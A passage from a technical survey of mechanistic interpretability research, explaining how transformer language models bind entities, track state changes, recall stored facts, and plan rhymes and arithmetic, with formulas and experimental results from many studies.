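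1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads give most weight to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. A pair of induction heads provides the same information by another route.
2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) read this record from the second "John" and change the queries of later heads so that they give less weight to both occurrences of "John".
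3. Name-mover heads, also at "to", then put most of their weight on "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one for the name and one for its position, and the position signal has the larger effect. The output of the induction heads therefore mainly gives later heads the position of "John", rather than predicting the next token, which is the role that gave these heads their name. The circuit also contains negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they copy. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging protects the model from large losses when it is wrong.

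When the researchers removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that usually contribute little did the copying instead. The researchers identified eight of these backup heads and suggest that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may have produced them.

Backup heads make it hard to tell when a circuit is complete. The 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference when every other attention head was replaced by its average output. But a complete circuit should also match the full model when both lose the same heads. It did when the heads were chosen at random, but when Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would break the match, they found some that left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart, nearly the size of the original effect. The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, although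 the model fails at the task if all of them after the first are removed.

If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, as the circuit implies, it should make more errors when both names are repeated, and it did. Inserting the sentence "Mary had a good day" before the last clause raised the share of prompts on which "John" beat "Mary" from 0.7% to 23%. Repeating "John" instead gave 0.4%. These figures compare only the two names, so a prompt can count as a success even when a third token has the highest logit. That may be why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on its version of the task.

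### Function vectors and few-shot prompts

A few-shot prompt gives examples of a task and leaves the last one unfinished, as in "hot: cold, tall: short, big:". The answer, "small", appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model can't produce it by copying. Todd et al. and Hendel et al. independently found that some attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector or task vector. Adding the vector for "give the opposite" to the network's internal state can make the network produce opposites without any examples.

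Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used this effect to score every head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For a task $t$, they averaged a head's output over many prompts to get $\bar a^t$. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "short", and inserted the average into a run on the shuffled prompt $\tilde p$. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer $y$:

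$$S_{\text{FV}} = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a^t) - P(y \mid \tilde p).$$

The 2% of heads with the highest function-vector scores hardly overlapped with the top 2% of induction heads. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and 5–15% of their heads in the others. The two scores are still related, since a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than about 90% of all heads.

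This correlation makes ablation results harder to interpret. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores reduced few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks. But when Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The difference grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model both kinds of head mattered about equally.

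Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of their disagreement with Olsson and colleagues to the choice of measure. When they measured how much the loss fell between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, although the difference shrank as models grew. A long text repeats many names and phrases, and copying them lowers the loss without helping the model recognise a task such as "give the opposite". Induction heads still explain well how models reuse sequences from the prompt, but they do not appear to drive most few-shot learning in models with a billion or more parameters.

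Induction heads may matter more than they appear to, because backup heads could hide some of their contribution, as they did for the name movers in GPT-2. Induction heads may also matter during training. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse, and they speculate that learning to copy makes the more abstract mechanism easier to learn.

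### Which property belongs to which entity

To answer a question about "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie", a model must keep track of who loves what, which researchers call binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that the model attaches the same abstract label, a binding ID, to the vectors of both members of a pair. "Pete" and "jam" might get ID 0, and "Ann" and "pie" ID 1. To say what Ann loves, the model retrieves the food whose ID matches hers. In support of this, they found that when they swapped the internal vectors of two properties, like the foods here, the model still paired each one with its original owner, because the labels had moved with the vectors.

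Later experiments linked these labels to the order of the pairs, as if the model looked up "the second food". Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that order is only part of the explanation. They gave models a list such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asked what Tim loves. Into this run they patched the vector at the last token from another run, which had the list "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" and a question about Ann. The patched vector could carry three kinds of information, each of which leads to a different answer:

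- If it carries a position, the second pair, the answer becomes "jam".
- If it carries the name in the question, Ann, the answer becomes "ale". The researchers call this the lexical mechanism.
- If it carries a pointer to the answer found in the other run, the answer becomes "pie". This is the reflexive mechanism.

All three mechanisms occurred in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The reflexive mechanism is useful because the architecture lets each position draw only on earlier ones. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" therefore can't contain "tea". To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to go to "tea" first and get a pointer from there back to "Tim".

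Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula for the logit of the candidate in pair $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

$i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the pairs that position, name and pointer select. The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so position also favours neighbouring pairs. The other two terms each favour exactly one pair. The curve's width $\sigma$ depends on where $i_P$ is in the list. The weights $w_{\text{lex}}$ and $w_{\text{ref}}$ likewise depend on where $i_L$ and $i_R$ are, while $w_{\text{pos}}$ is constant across the list. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's real probabilities. A version that used only position and selected exactly one pair scored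 0.44, which is worse than giving every pair the same probability. The probabilities were averaged over many prompts, so agreement on a single prompt could be lower.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) recovers separate sets of directions for order and for names in the queries and keys of attention heads. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied texts that give several properties of each entity, such as a person's birthplace and current home. In the middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models, they found a plane in which the vectors of the cities form a rough grid. One direction corresponds to the order of the people and the other to the order of the relations. If the prompt says that Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, and that Jose was born in Austin and lives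 in Berlin, then "Sean to Phoenix, Jose to" should lead to "Austin". Shifting the relation by one step in this plane lowered the logits of answers like "Austin" and raised those of answers like "Berlin". Shifting the vectors along random directions had little effect.

Attention suits this kind of lookup, but it may not be necessary. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks to continue patterns such as "fig owl owl, pen cup" with "cup". To test whether a network had an internal representation of the rule, they swapped the average vector for this pattern (ABB) with the one for ABA and counted how often the answer changed to match. The answer changed in 5% of cases with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, in nearly all cases with 500 or more tokens, and in 95% with 100 tokens and ten rules. Replacing standard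 attention with weaker variants made little difference, and even plain multilayer perceptrons with no attention showed the same signs of representing the rule. Varied training data therefore seems to matter more than the architecture, at least for short patterns of fixed length. The transformers in this study applied the rule differently from pretrained language models, so the results don't directly explain how pretrained models acquire their circuits.

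### When the facts change

Suppose Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and the prompt then says to swap their contents. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found that Gemma and Llama models keep the original pairs and apply the swap only when a question requires it. When asked about Box R, the model redirects its lookup to the sock's original mention. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to reach 89% accuracy. The full model reached 100%, and random sets of 38 heads reached 34%.

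Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, reached a similar conclusion for longer series of changes. They trained linear probes on CodeLlama-13B's last vector, just before the model names the contents of a box. For objects mentioned in the prompt, the probes correctly classified whether an object was in that box nearly 90% of the time, but they identified which of the seven boxes it was in less than 30% of the time. A failed probe is weak evidence by itself, but Oh and Demberg's patching experiments support the same conclusion.

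This shortcut can fail. Tang and colleagues found that an instruction to remove an object marks the object as removed without linking the mark to a particular box. The mark makes the model less likely to name that object as the contents of any box. In the standard test there is only one of each object, so the model still answers correctly. The researchers then wrote prompts in which they expected the mark to cause wrong answers.

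| Prompt | Object wrongly left out, CodeLlama-13B | Object wrongly left out, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from Box 0, although it is in Box 3; ask about Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill; remove the one in Box 0; ask about Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0; ask about Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark from the model's internal vectors brought the object back in 59–74% of the failures with the hat and the pill. This worked less well for the peach, where the model also had to get the order of two instructions right. The larger model made fewer errors on all three prompts, but it still failed about half the time when told to remove an object from a box that didn't contain it.

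### Many facts and long contexts

Even facts that never change become harder to retrieve as their number grows. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, a preprint from a company, gave open models lists of people and tasks, followed by some irrelevant text and a question about one person. They defined a model's capacity as the number of pairs at which its accuracy has fallen halfway from its level with a single pair to chance. Across 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew roughly as

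$$K_{50} = c\,N^{0.82},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, so doubling a model's size would raise its capacity by about 77%. The fit is loose, and the models come from only four families.

A coarser test of 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters found capacities from 3 to 24 pairs, where 24 was the longest list tested. Size made little difference in Pythia, an older model family, where capacity stayed between 3 and 6 pairs as size grew 29-fold. The median capacity was 3 pairs for models trained with pre-2023 methods and 16 for those trained with newer ones. But in the sample of models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers found no clear effect of training method after accounting for size. That sample included only three newer models, too few to settle the question.

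A fact's position in the prompt matters too. In lists of 20 groups, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position almost entirely determined the patched answer for the first and last groups, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. There the positional signal spread over several neighbouring groups, and the model relied more on names and pointers. When the researchers added 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical mechanism also weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this could explain why models often use information in the middle of a long context less well than information at either end, an effect that Liu and colleagues described in 2024 as "lost in the middle". The explanation is plausible, but short made-up facts separated by filler are very different from a real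 document.

The softmax creates another difficulty. Suppose one position among $n$ holds the needed fact, and its attention score is higher than all the others by a margin $m$. If the others are equal, the fact gets the weight

$$\alpha = \frac{e^m}{e^m + n - 1}.$$

With a margin of 8, this weight is 0.75 in a context of 1,000 tokens but only 0.03 in one of 100,000. To keep the same weight in the longer context, the margin would have to rise by about 4.6. A head that reliably retrieves a fact from a page may therefore fail to retrieve it from a book. The formula doesn't predict where a given model will fail, because real scores are uneven and training on long texts can teach a model to produce larger margins.

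The weights must add up to 1 even when there is nothing useful to retrieve. An induction head at a word that has not occurred before still has to put its weight somewhere. In many language models, such heads put most of it on the first token of the context, which every later position can reach. Xiao and colleagues named these positions attention sinks in 2023. If the value vector at the sink is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. If the sink's score is 10 and 1,000 other tokens score 0, the sink gets 96% of the weight. If one of those other tokens is a real match and scores 14 instead, it gets 98%.

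A large attention weight on the first token is therefore no evidence that the token matters to the answer, but removing the token can still harm the output. Some programs handle very long conversations by discarding the oldest stored keys and values. Once this discards the first token, which acts as the attention sink, its weight moves to tokens whose values are not close to zero. Xiao and colleagues found that the quality of the text then collapses, and that keeping the first few tokens along with the most recent ones prevents this. The model's predictions then stay fluent, but the model still can't use anything from the discarded part of the conversation.

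## How facts learned in training are recalled

Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a language model continues with "German", although the prompt doesn't contain the answer. The network must therefore get it from its parameters. According to the standard account, this takes three steps:

1. In the first layers, attention heads gather information from the tokens of the name at the last of them, "Merkel".
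2. Early MLP layers add vectors at that position that encode facts about her, such as her country, her profession and her language. Researchers call this enrichment.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the final token, "is", extract the fact that the prompt asks for and raise the logit of "German".

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, call this account canonical but note that newer studies find several mechanisms at different positions whose effects add together.

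### MLP layers as key-value memories

The second step relies on a way of rewriting the MLP formula as a sum over neurons. Let $k_i$ be row $i$ of $W_1$ and $v_i$ column $i$ of $W_2$. Then

$$m(h) = \sum_i \phi\big(k_i \cdot N(h) + b_{1,i}\big)\, v_i + b_2.$$

Each neuron compares the current vector with its key $k_i$ and adds its value $v_i$ in proportion to the match. If the vector at "Merkel" activates only two neurons, with strengths 2 and 0.5, the layer adds $2v_1 + 0.5v_2$, plus the constant $b_2$. These keys and values are fixed parameters, whereas the network computes the keys and values in attention for each context. Unlike attention weights, the activations don't have to sum to 1, so a layer can retrieve many values at once or almost none.

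In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) looked for recognisable meanings in the keys and values of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 random keys, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most, and asked graduate students to find patterns shared by at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. For example, a key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Lower layers generally responded to wording and upper layers to topics.

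The researchers then multiplied each value by the output matrix to read it as a next-token prediction. In the upper layers, a value's top token matched the token that followed its key's strongest example in up to 3.5% of cases, which is low but well above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing. In the first ten layers the rate was close to zero, perhaps because those layers encode information differently from the final one.

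A language model usually recalls a fact by combining many neurons' values in a weighted sum, rather than by using one neuron dedicated to that fact. A typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value.

### The experiments behind the three steps

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of activation patching called causal tracing to find which internal vectors matter for recalling a fact. They first ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In a second run, they added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which made the model less likely to predict "Seattle". In a third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector from the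 first run.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector after layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only an MLP layer's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts when they process the end of a name.

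In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked attention between chosen positions to trace how information reaches the answer. They used about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 answered correctly, and about as many for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Preventing the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt, which specifies the relation (the property asked for), reduced it by 35–45%. This second effect occurred in earlier layers than the first.

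The researchers also used the logit lens on the vector at the last token of the subject. For "Joe Montana", the top tokens included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Setting ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at that position reduced this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. Enrichment in GPT-2 therefore depends mainly on early MLP layers.

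Evidence for the third step is weaker. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer's output at the final position had the model's eventual answer as its top token. The rate fell to 30.2% when the researchers blocked attention to the subject. Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average at the subject's position, so attention did more than copy the most prominent fact. But the MLP layers also produced the answer in 31.3% of prompts. And in 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer, a head's own parameters linked the subject to it, so attention heads probably store some of the knowledge.

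The relative importance of MLP layers and attention in recalling facts also varies between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, a 2025 comparison of architectures, confirms the role of early MLP layers in GPT-type models but finds that Qwen-based models rely more on attention.

### Several routes to one fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested which of the early layers a particular fact needs, using 2,000 facts each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They first looked for the earliest layer after which the vector at the name needed no more processing. To test a layer, they gave its output at that position to all later layers and checked whether the answer stayed the same. The earliest such layer was on average 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, which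 agrees with the standard account that enrichment happens early.

Next they tested which of those layers the model could do without. They passed Merkel's vector from one chosen layer to another and filled the layers in between with vectors from "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". In one illustration, jumping from the embedding to layer 4 preserved "German", but jumping to layer 5 produced "English". They repeated the search until they had a path from which the model could skip no more layers. These paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding. A third of Llama's paths and 79% of Qwen's left out at least one layer.

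When the researchers let the search end in later layers, they found a second, longer path for about 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. These paths ended around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of the prompts, the early part of one path worked with the later part of the other.

Hochman and colleagues conclude that it is misleading to say facts are stored in specific MLP layers. Their results are evidence against a single storage site, but each step in a path is a whole layer, with both attention and an MLP, and a necessary layer may transform the vector without storing anything. The researchers also don't know whether a model uses the second path in ordinary operation. Word order may matter too. In the Merkel prompt, "mother tongue" comes before the name, so the vector at "Merkel" can already encode which fact is requested. They saw no clear effect of order, but few of their prompts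 put the name first.

### Facts in the geometry of embeddings

MLP layers don't have to store the facts themselves. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, show that a network can encode them in the vectors that represent the subjects, and use the MLP only to select the right one. Suppose Merkel's vector has a block (0, 1) for her language and a block (1, 0) for her profession. The prompt supplies a signal $g$ that is 1 for the block it asks for and 0 for the other. A neuron that computes

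$$\text{ReLU}(x + g - 1)$$

for each entry $x$ leaves the language block unchanged and turns the profession block into zeros. The same neurons work for any person, because they contain no facts about anyone.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can recall $R$ facts about each of $N$ subjects in this way, with embeddings whose length grows only as $R \log N$. Key-value storage with random embeddings needs a number of attention or MLP parameters roughly proportional to $NR$. The new construction moves the facts from the MLP to the embedding table, but it doesn't save many parameters overall because that table still has a row for every subject.

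Small models learn this kind of solution in training. The researchers trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 facts per subject, the models learned all of them using embeddings of 128 entries. When the subjects' embeddings stayed random, the models needed at least 512 entries. In another test, the researchers froze a trained network, invented new facts and constructed embeddings that encoded them. The frozen MLP got many of the new facts right without further training, which a lookup table of the old facts couldn't do.

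For pretrained models, the evidence is only correlational. In three Llama and Qwen models, a linear probe on the vector at the end of a name ranked the right answer first for 53–55% of the facts the model knew. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 14–18%. The probes worked best about three-quarters of the way through the network and less well on the initial embeddings. That makes sense for a name of several tokens, such as Angela Merkel, because no single row of the embedding table can hold the facts about her. Early layers would first have to build a vector for the full name, perhaps with key-value memories. The geometric account and the standard account may therefore be compatible.

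### Facts that change with time

The answers to many questions depend on the date. For example, Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studies how four models with 7–8 billion parameters use the year when completing "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for".

They found two routes. On the first, the model adds information about the year to the vectors at the name's tokens, and the vector at the end of the name comes to favour the right club. Attention heads then transfer this information to the final position. To test those heads, the researchers selected the 10% whose attention to the name changed most when the relation changed. Removing the information these heads read from the end of the name changed the model's top answer in 52–67% of prompts, compared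 with 8–12% for comparable random heads.

On the second route, the final position attends directly to the year, and MLP layers there use it to produce a higher logit for one club than the other. When the researchers inserted the signal from a different year into this route, the logit difference between the two clubs moved 37–49% of the way towards its value for that year. Holding the MLP outputs fixed removed almost all of this shift. The three-step account does not include these late MLP layers, although Geva and colleagues had already seen MLP layers extract some answers.

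The effects of the two routes are roughly additive, and most prompts use both. The route through the name contributed 64–75% of the combined effect for questions about political and other offices, but only 20–46% for questions about sports teams. All of these results come from English prompts that begin with the year. If the year came after the name, the model couldn't use it when processing the name's tokens, and the route through the name would not exist in this form.

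### Editing a fact

If a particular MLP layer recalls where the Space Needle is, changing that layer should change the answer. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the whole matrix $W_2$ of one MLP layer as a memory. The key $k_*$ is now the vector of all neuron activations at the end of "Space Needle", averaged over several contexts. An optimiser finds an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what else it predicts about the Space Needle. ROME then replaces $W_2$ with

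$$\hat W = W_2 + \frac{(v_* - W_2 k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

where $C$ measures how activations vary together in a sample of Wikipedia text. For any key $k$, the output of the edited matrix is

$$\hat W k = W_2 k + \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - W_2 k_*).$$

For the Space Needle, the fraction is 1, so the output is exactly $v_*$. If the fraction for another landmark is 0.1, its output shifts by a tenth as much. The edit is therefore precise only if different subjects have keys that differ enough.

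On a standard test with 10,000 facts, ROME raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on the target statements from 22.2% to 99.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer raised it to 99.6%. Getting a model to repeat a new fact is therefore easy, so success is weak evidence that the edited layer stored the old fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that causal tracing doesn't identify the best layer to edit. Edits often worked as well or better in layers where tracing had found little effect. Tracing finds vectors that carry the answer in a normal run, whereas an edit works anywhere that a new vector can reach the logits. Suppose several middle layers together raise the logit of "Seattle" by 5. Editing another layer to raise the logit of "Paris" by 8 will change the answer, even if that layer originally played no part in recalling the Space Needle's location.

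Hochman and colleagues propose a related explanation, that an edit can succeed at any layer the vector must pass through, whether or not that layer stores the fact. Because the model has redundant paths, it may still contain "Seattle" after the edit and produce it when a differently worded prompt activates the edited key less strongly.

### How much a model can store

Researchers can measure how much factual knowledge a model stores without knowing where it stores any fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled sets of facts such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.) and estimated a maximum of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Naming one of 200 equally likely countries takes $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6 bits, which would fill about four parameters. The estimate held even when they stored each parameter in 8 bits.

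In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random sequences of tokens and found that they could memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. Random sequences contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them, and the amount memorised is the reduction in the number of bits needed to encode them. For instance, if each token is one of 2,048 equally likely possibilities, encoding it takes 11 bits. If the trained model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, encoding it with the model takes 1 bit, so the model has memorised 10 bits.

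The two numbers differ partly because they measure different things. Morris and colleagues count every bit stored, including partial memories that would not produce the right token. Allen-Zhu and Li count only knowledge that a model can use to answer questions, and their models probably also use some capacity for names and sentence structure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the estimates into a range of 2–4 bits.

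At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 3.6 gigabytes. Its parameters take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits, the capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model at 2 bits per parameter, is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

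These are limits under favourable conditions. A model learns less from facts that appear rarely in its training data, and Morris and colleagues' largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a much less optimistic 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in the Wikidata database would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

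### Facts learned in one direction

A model may learn a fact in one direction but fail to recall it in the other. Berglund and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. GPT-4 correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but questions such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" only 33% of the time. Ordinary text mentions the celebrity far more often than the parent, which could explain some of the difference, so the researchers also fine-tuned models on invented facts that were always stated in the same order. When questions reversed that order, accuracy was close to zero.

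Key-value storage makes this result easier to understand. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of her name after his. The training loss for that sentence does not require a key for "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" that retrieves "Tom Cruise". The same models could reverse a fact that was in the prompt, since attention can look up either name there.

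Recall can also depend on the format of the prompt. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on artificial sentences about 256 subjects with eight kinds of attribute. It learned the facts, but its accuracy was near zero on prompts in the style of "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,", which required it to infer from the examples that the answer should be a country. After fine-tuning on such prompts for half of the subjects, it also succeeded with the other half, because fine-tuning had taught it to retrieve facts that it already stored.

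### Invented answers

A model with no stored answer should say so, but the softmax still gives every token a probability, so the model can easily produce a plausible name instead. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features in Gemma 2 models that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Strengthening the known-entity feature made a chat model invent facts about people who don't exist, and strengthening the unknown-entity feature made it refuse to answer questions about real people it knew.

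Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default, and known-entity features suppress them. The mechanism fails when a name activates the known-entity features but the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write, apparently because his name had triggered the features that suppress refusal. These experiments establish a cause of invented answers, but not how often it operates in ordinary use.

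A model with too little storage can also mix up facts about the same subject. When Ravfogel and colleagues made the embeddings in their small models too short to hold all the facts, 78–84% of the errors were true facts about the right subject but for the wrong relation, as if a model gave Merkel's birthplace when asked for her profession. Random guessing would have produced such errors 0.37% of the time. The researchers suggest that some invented answers in large models may be similar mixtures of stored facts, but they haven't tested this.

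### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

A prompt may state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital. Attention can copy "London" from the prompt, while the stored fact favours "Warsaw". *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) found that which answer GPT-2 and Pythia models give depends strongly on how often the country and the city appeared in the training text. Some attention heads promoted the answer in the prompt and others the memorised one. Changing the strength of a single head could make a model give the prompt's answer 88% of the time.

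Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) studied a more practical version of the problem in *ClashEval*. They gave six models, including GPT-4o, more than 1,200 questions along with documents in which they had altered the answer. Even when models had answered correctly without the document, they adopted its wrong answer more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the altered answer was implausible, and more often when they had given their own answer a low probability. Following the document can be the right choice, since it may be more recent than the training text. If Ronaldo has changed clubs since that text was written, a model that gives its stored answer will be wrong.

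## Intermediate conclusions and plans inside the network

A language model might complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by recalling two facts in a single forward pass, first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. It might instead have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" together go with "Austin", without ever representing Texas. Both processes produce the same answer, so researchers have to look for a representation of Texas inside the network and then test whether the answer depends on it.

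### Sparse dictionaries

To rebuild an internal vector $h$ from a few feature directions, a sparse autoencoder first computes a long list of strengths $c$, most of them zero, and then the reconstruction $\hat h$:

$$c = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d\, c + b_d.$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, scaled to length 1. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i c_i,$$

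where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second makes it costly to use many features. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The vector (2, 2) is then either 2 of the first plus 2 of the second, a total strength of 4, or about 2.8 of the third alone. The penalty favours the single feature.

A sparse autoencoder describes the network's state at one point, but not how the network gets from there to the next state. A transcoder uses the same kind of feature list to imitate an MLP layer, learning to predict the layer's output from its input. Each feature therefore has a condition that activates it and a vector that it adds to the predicted output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features.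 In a cross-layer transcoder, features can also add to the outputs of later MLP layers. The researchers named features by reading texts that activated them, so a label such as "Texas" is an interpretation.

### Attribution graphs

Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a more readable imitation of the network, called the replacement model. Its internal vectors differ somewhat from the original's, so for each prompt Lindsey and colleagues add error nodes, which correct the transcoder's errors but have no interpretation of their own. They also hold the attention weights from the original run fixed, along with the normalisation scales. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes. If a "Dallas" feature has strength 3 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has weight 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to that sum.

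An attribution graph shows features as nodes and their contributions as arrows. The researchers remove the weak arrows and group features with similar meanings by hand. For the Dallas prompt, one path runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combines with "capital" to activate features that raise the logit of "Austin". Another path runs from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through "Texas", so the model uses both routes at once.

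The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model because it describes the replacement model. To test it, the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in Claude. The "Texas" features weakened, features that promote capitals in general barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they found with a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Some replacements that were not US states worked only when applied more strongly.

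Changes in the answer are the best evidence here, because the researchers' procedure holds the early layers at their altered values, which makes some of the effects on other features agree with the graph automatically.

### Rhymes chosen before the line

Claude 3.5 Haiku represented possible rhymes for the second line of a couplet before writing any of that line. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "starving rabbit". The attribution graph traced "rabbit" back to the line break between them, where features for the sound of "it" had activated features for possible endings, including "rabbit" and "habit". A model that writes one token at a time could instead have started the second line without a plan and selected a rhyme only at the last word.

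Suppressing these features and strengthening one for "green" changed the probability of the last word only when done at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words that led up to it. The "rabbit" features promoted comparisons such as "like a", and suppressing them changed the wording to suit "habit". When Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, the ending changed from "peaceful night" to "verdant green".

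The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the words it planned.

### Arithmetic and the model's account of it

For 36 + 59, the graph again shows two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses only the last digits. There, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 promotes answers that end in 5, and together the two paths select 95.

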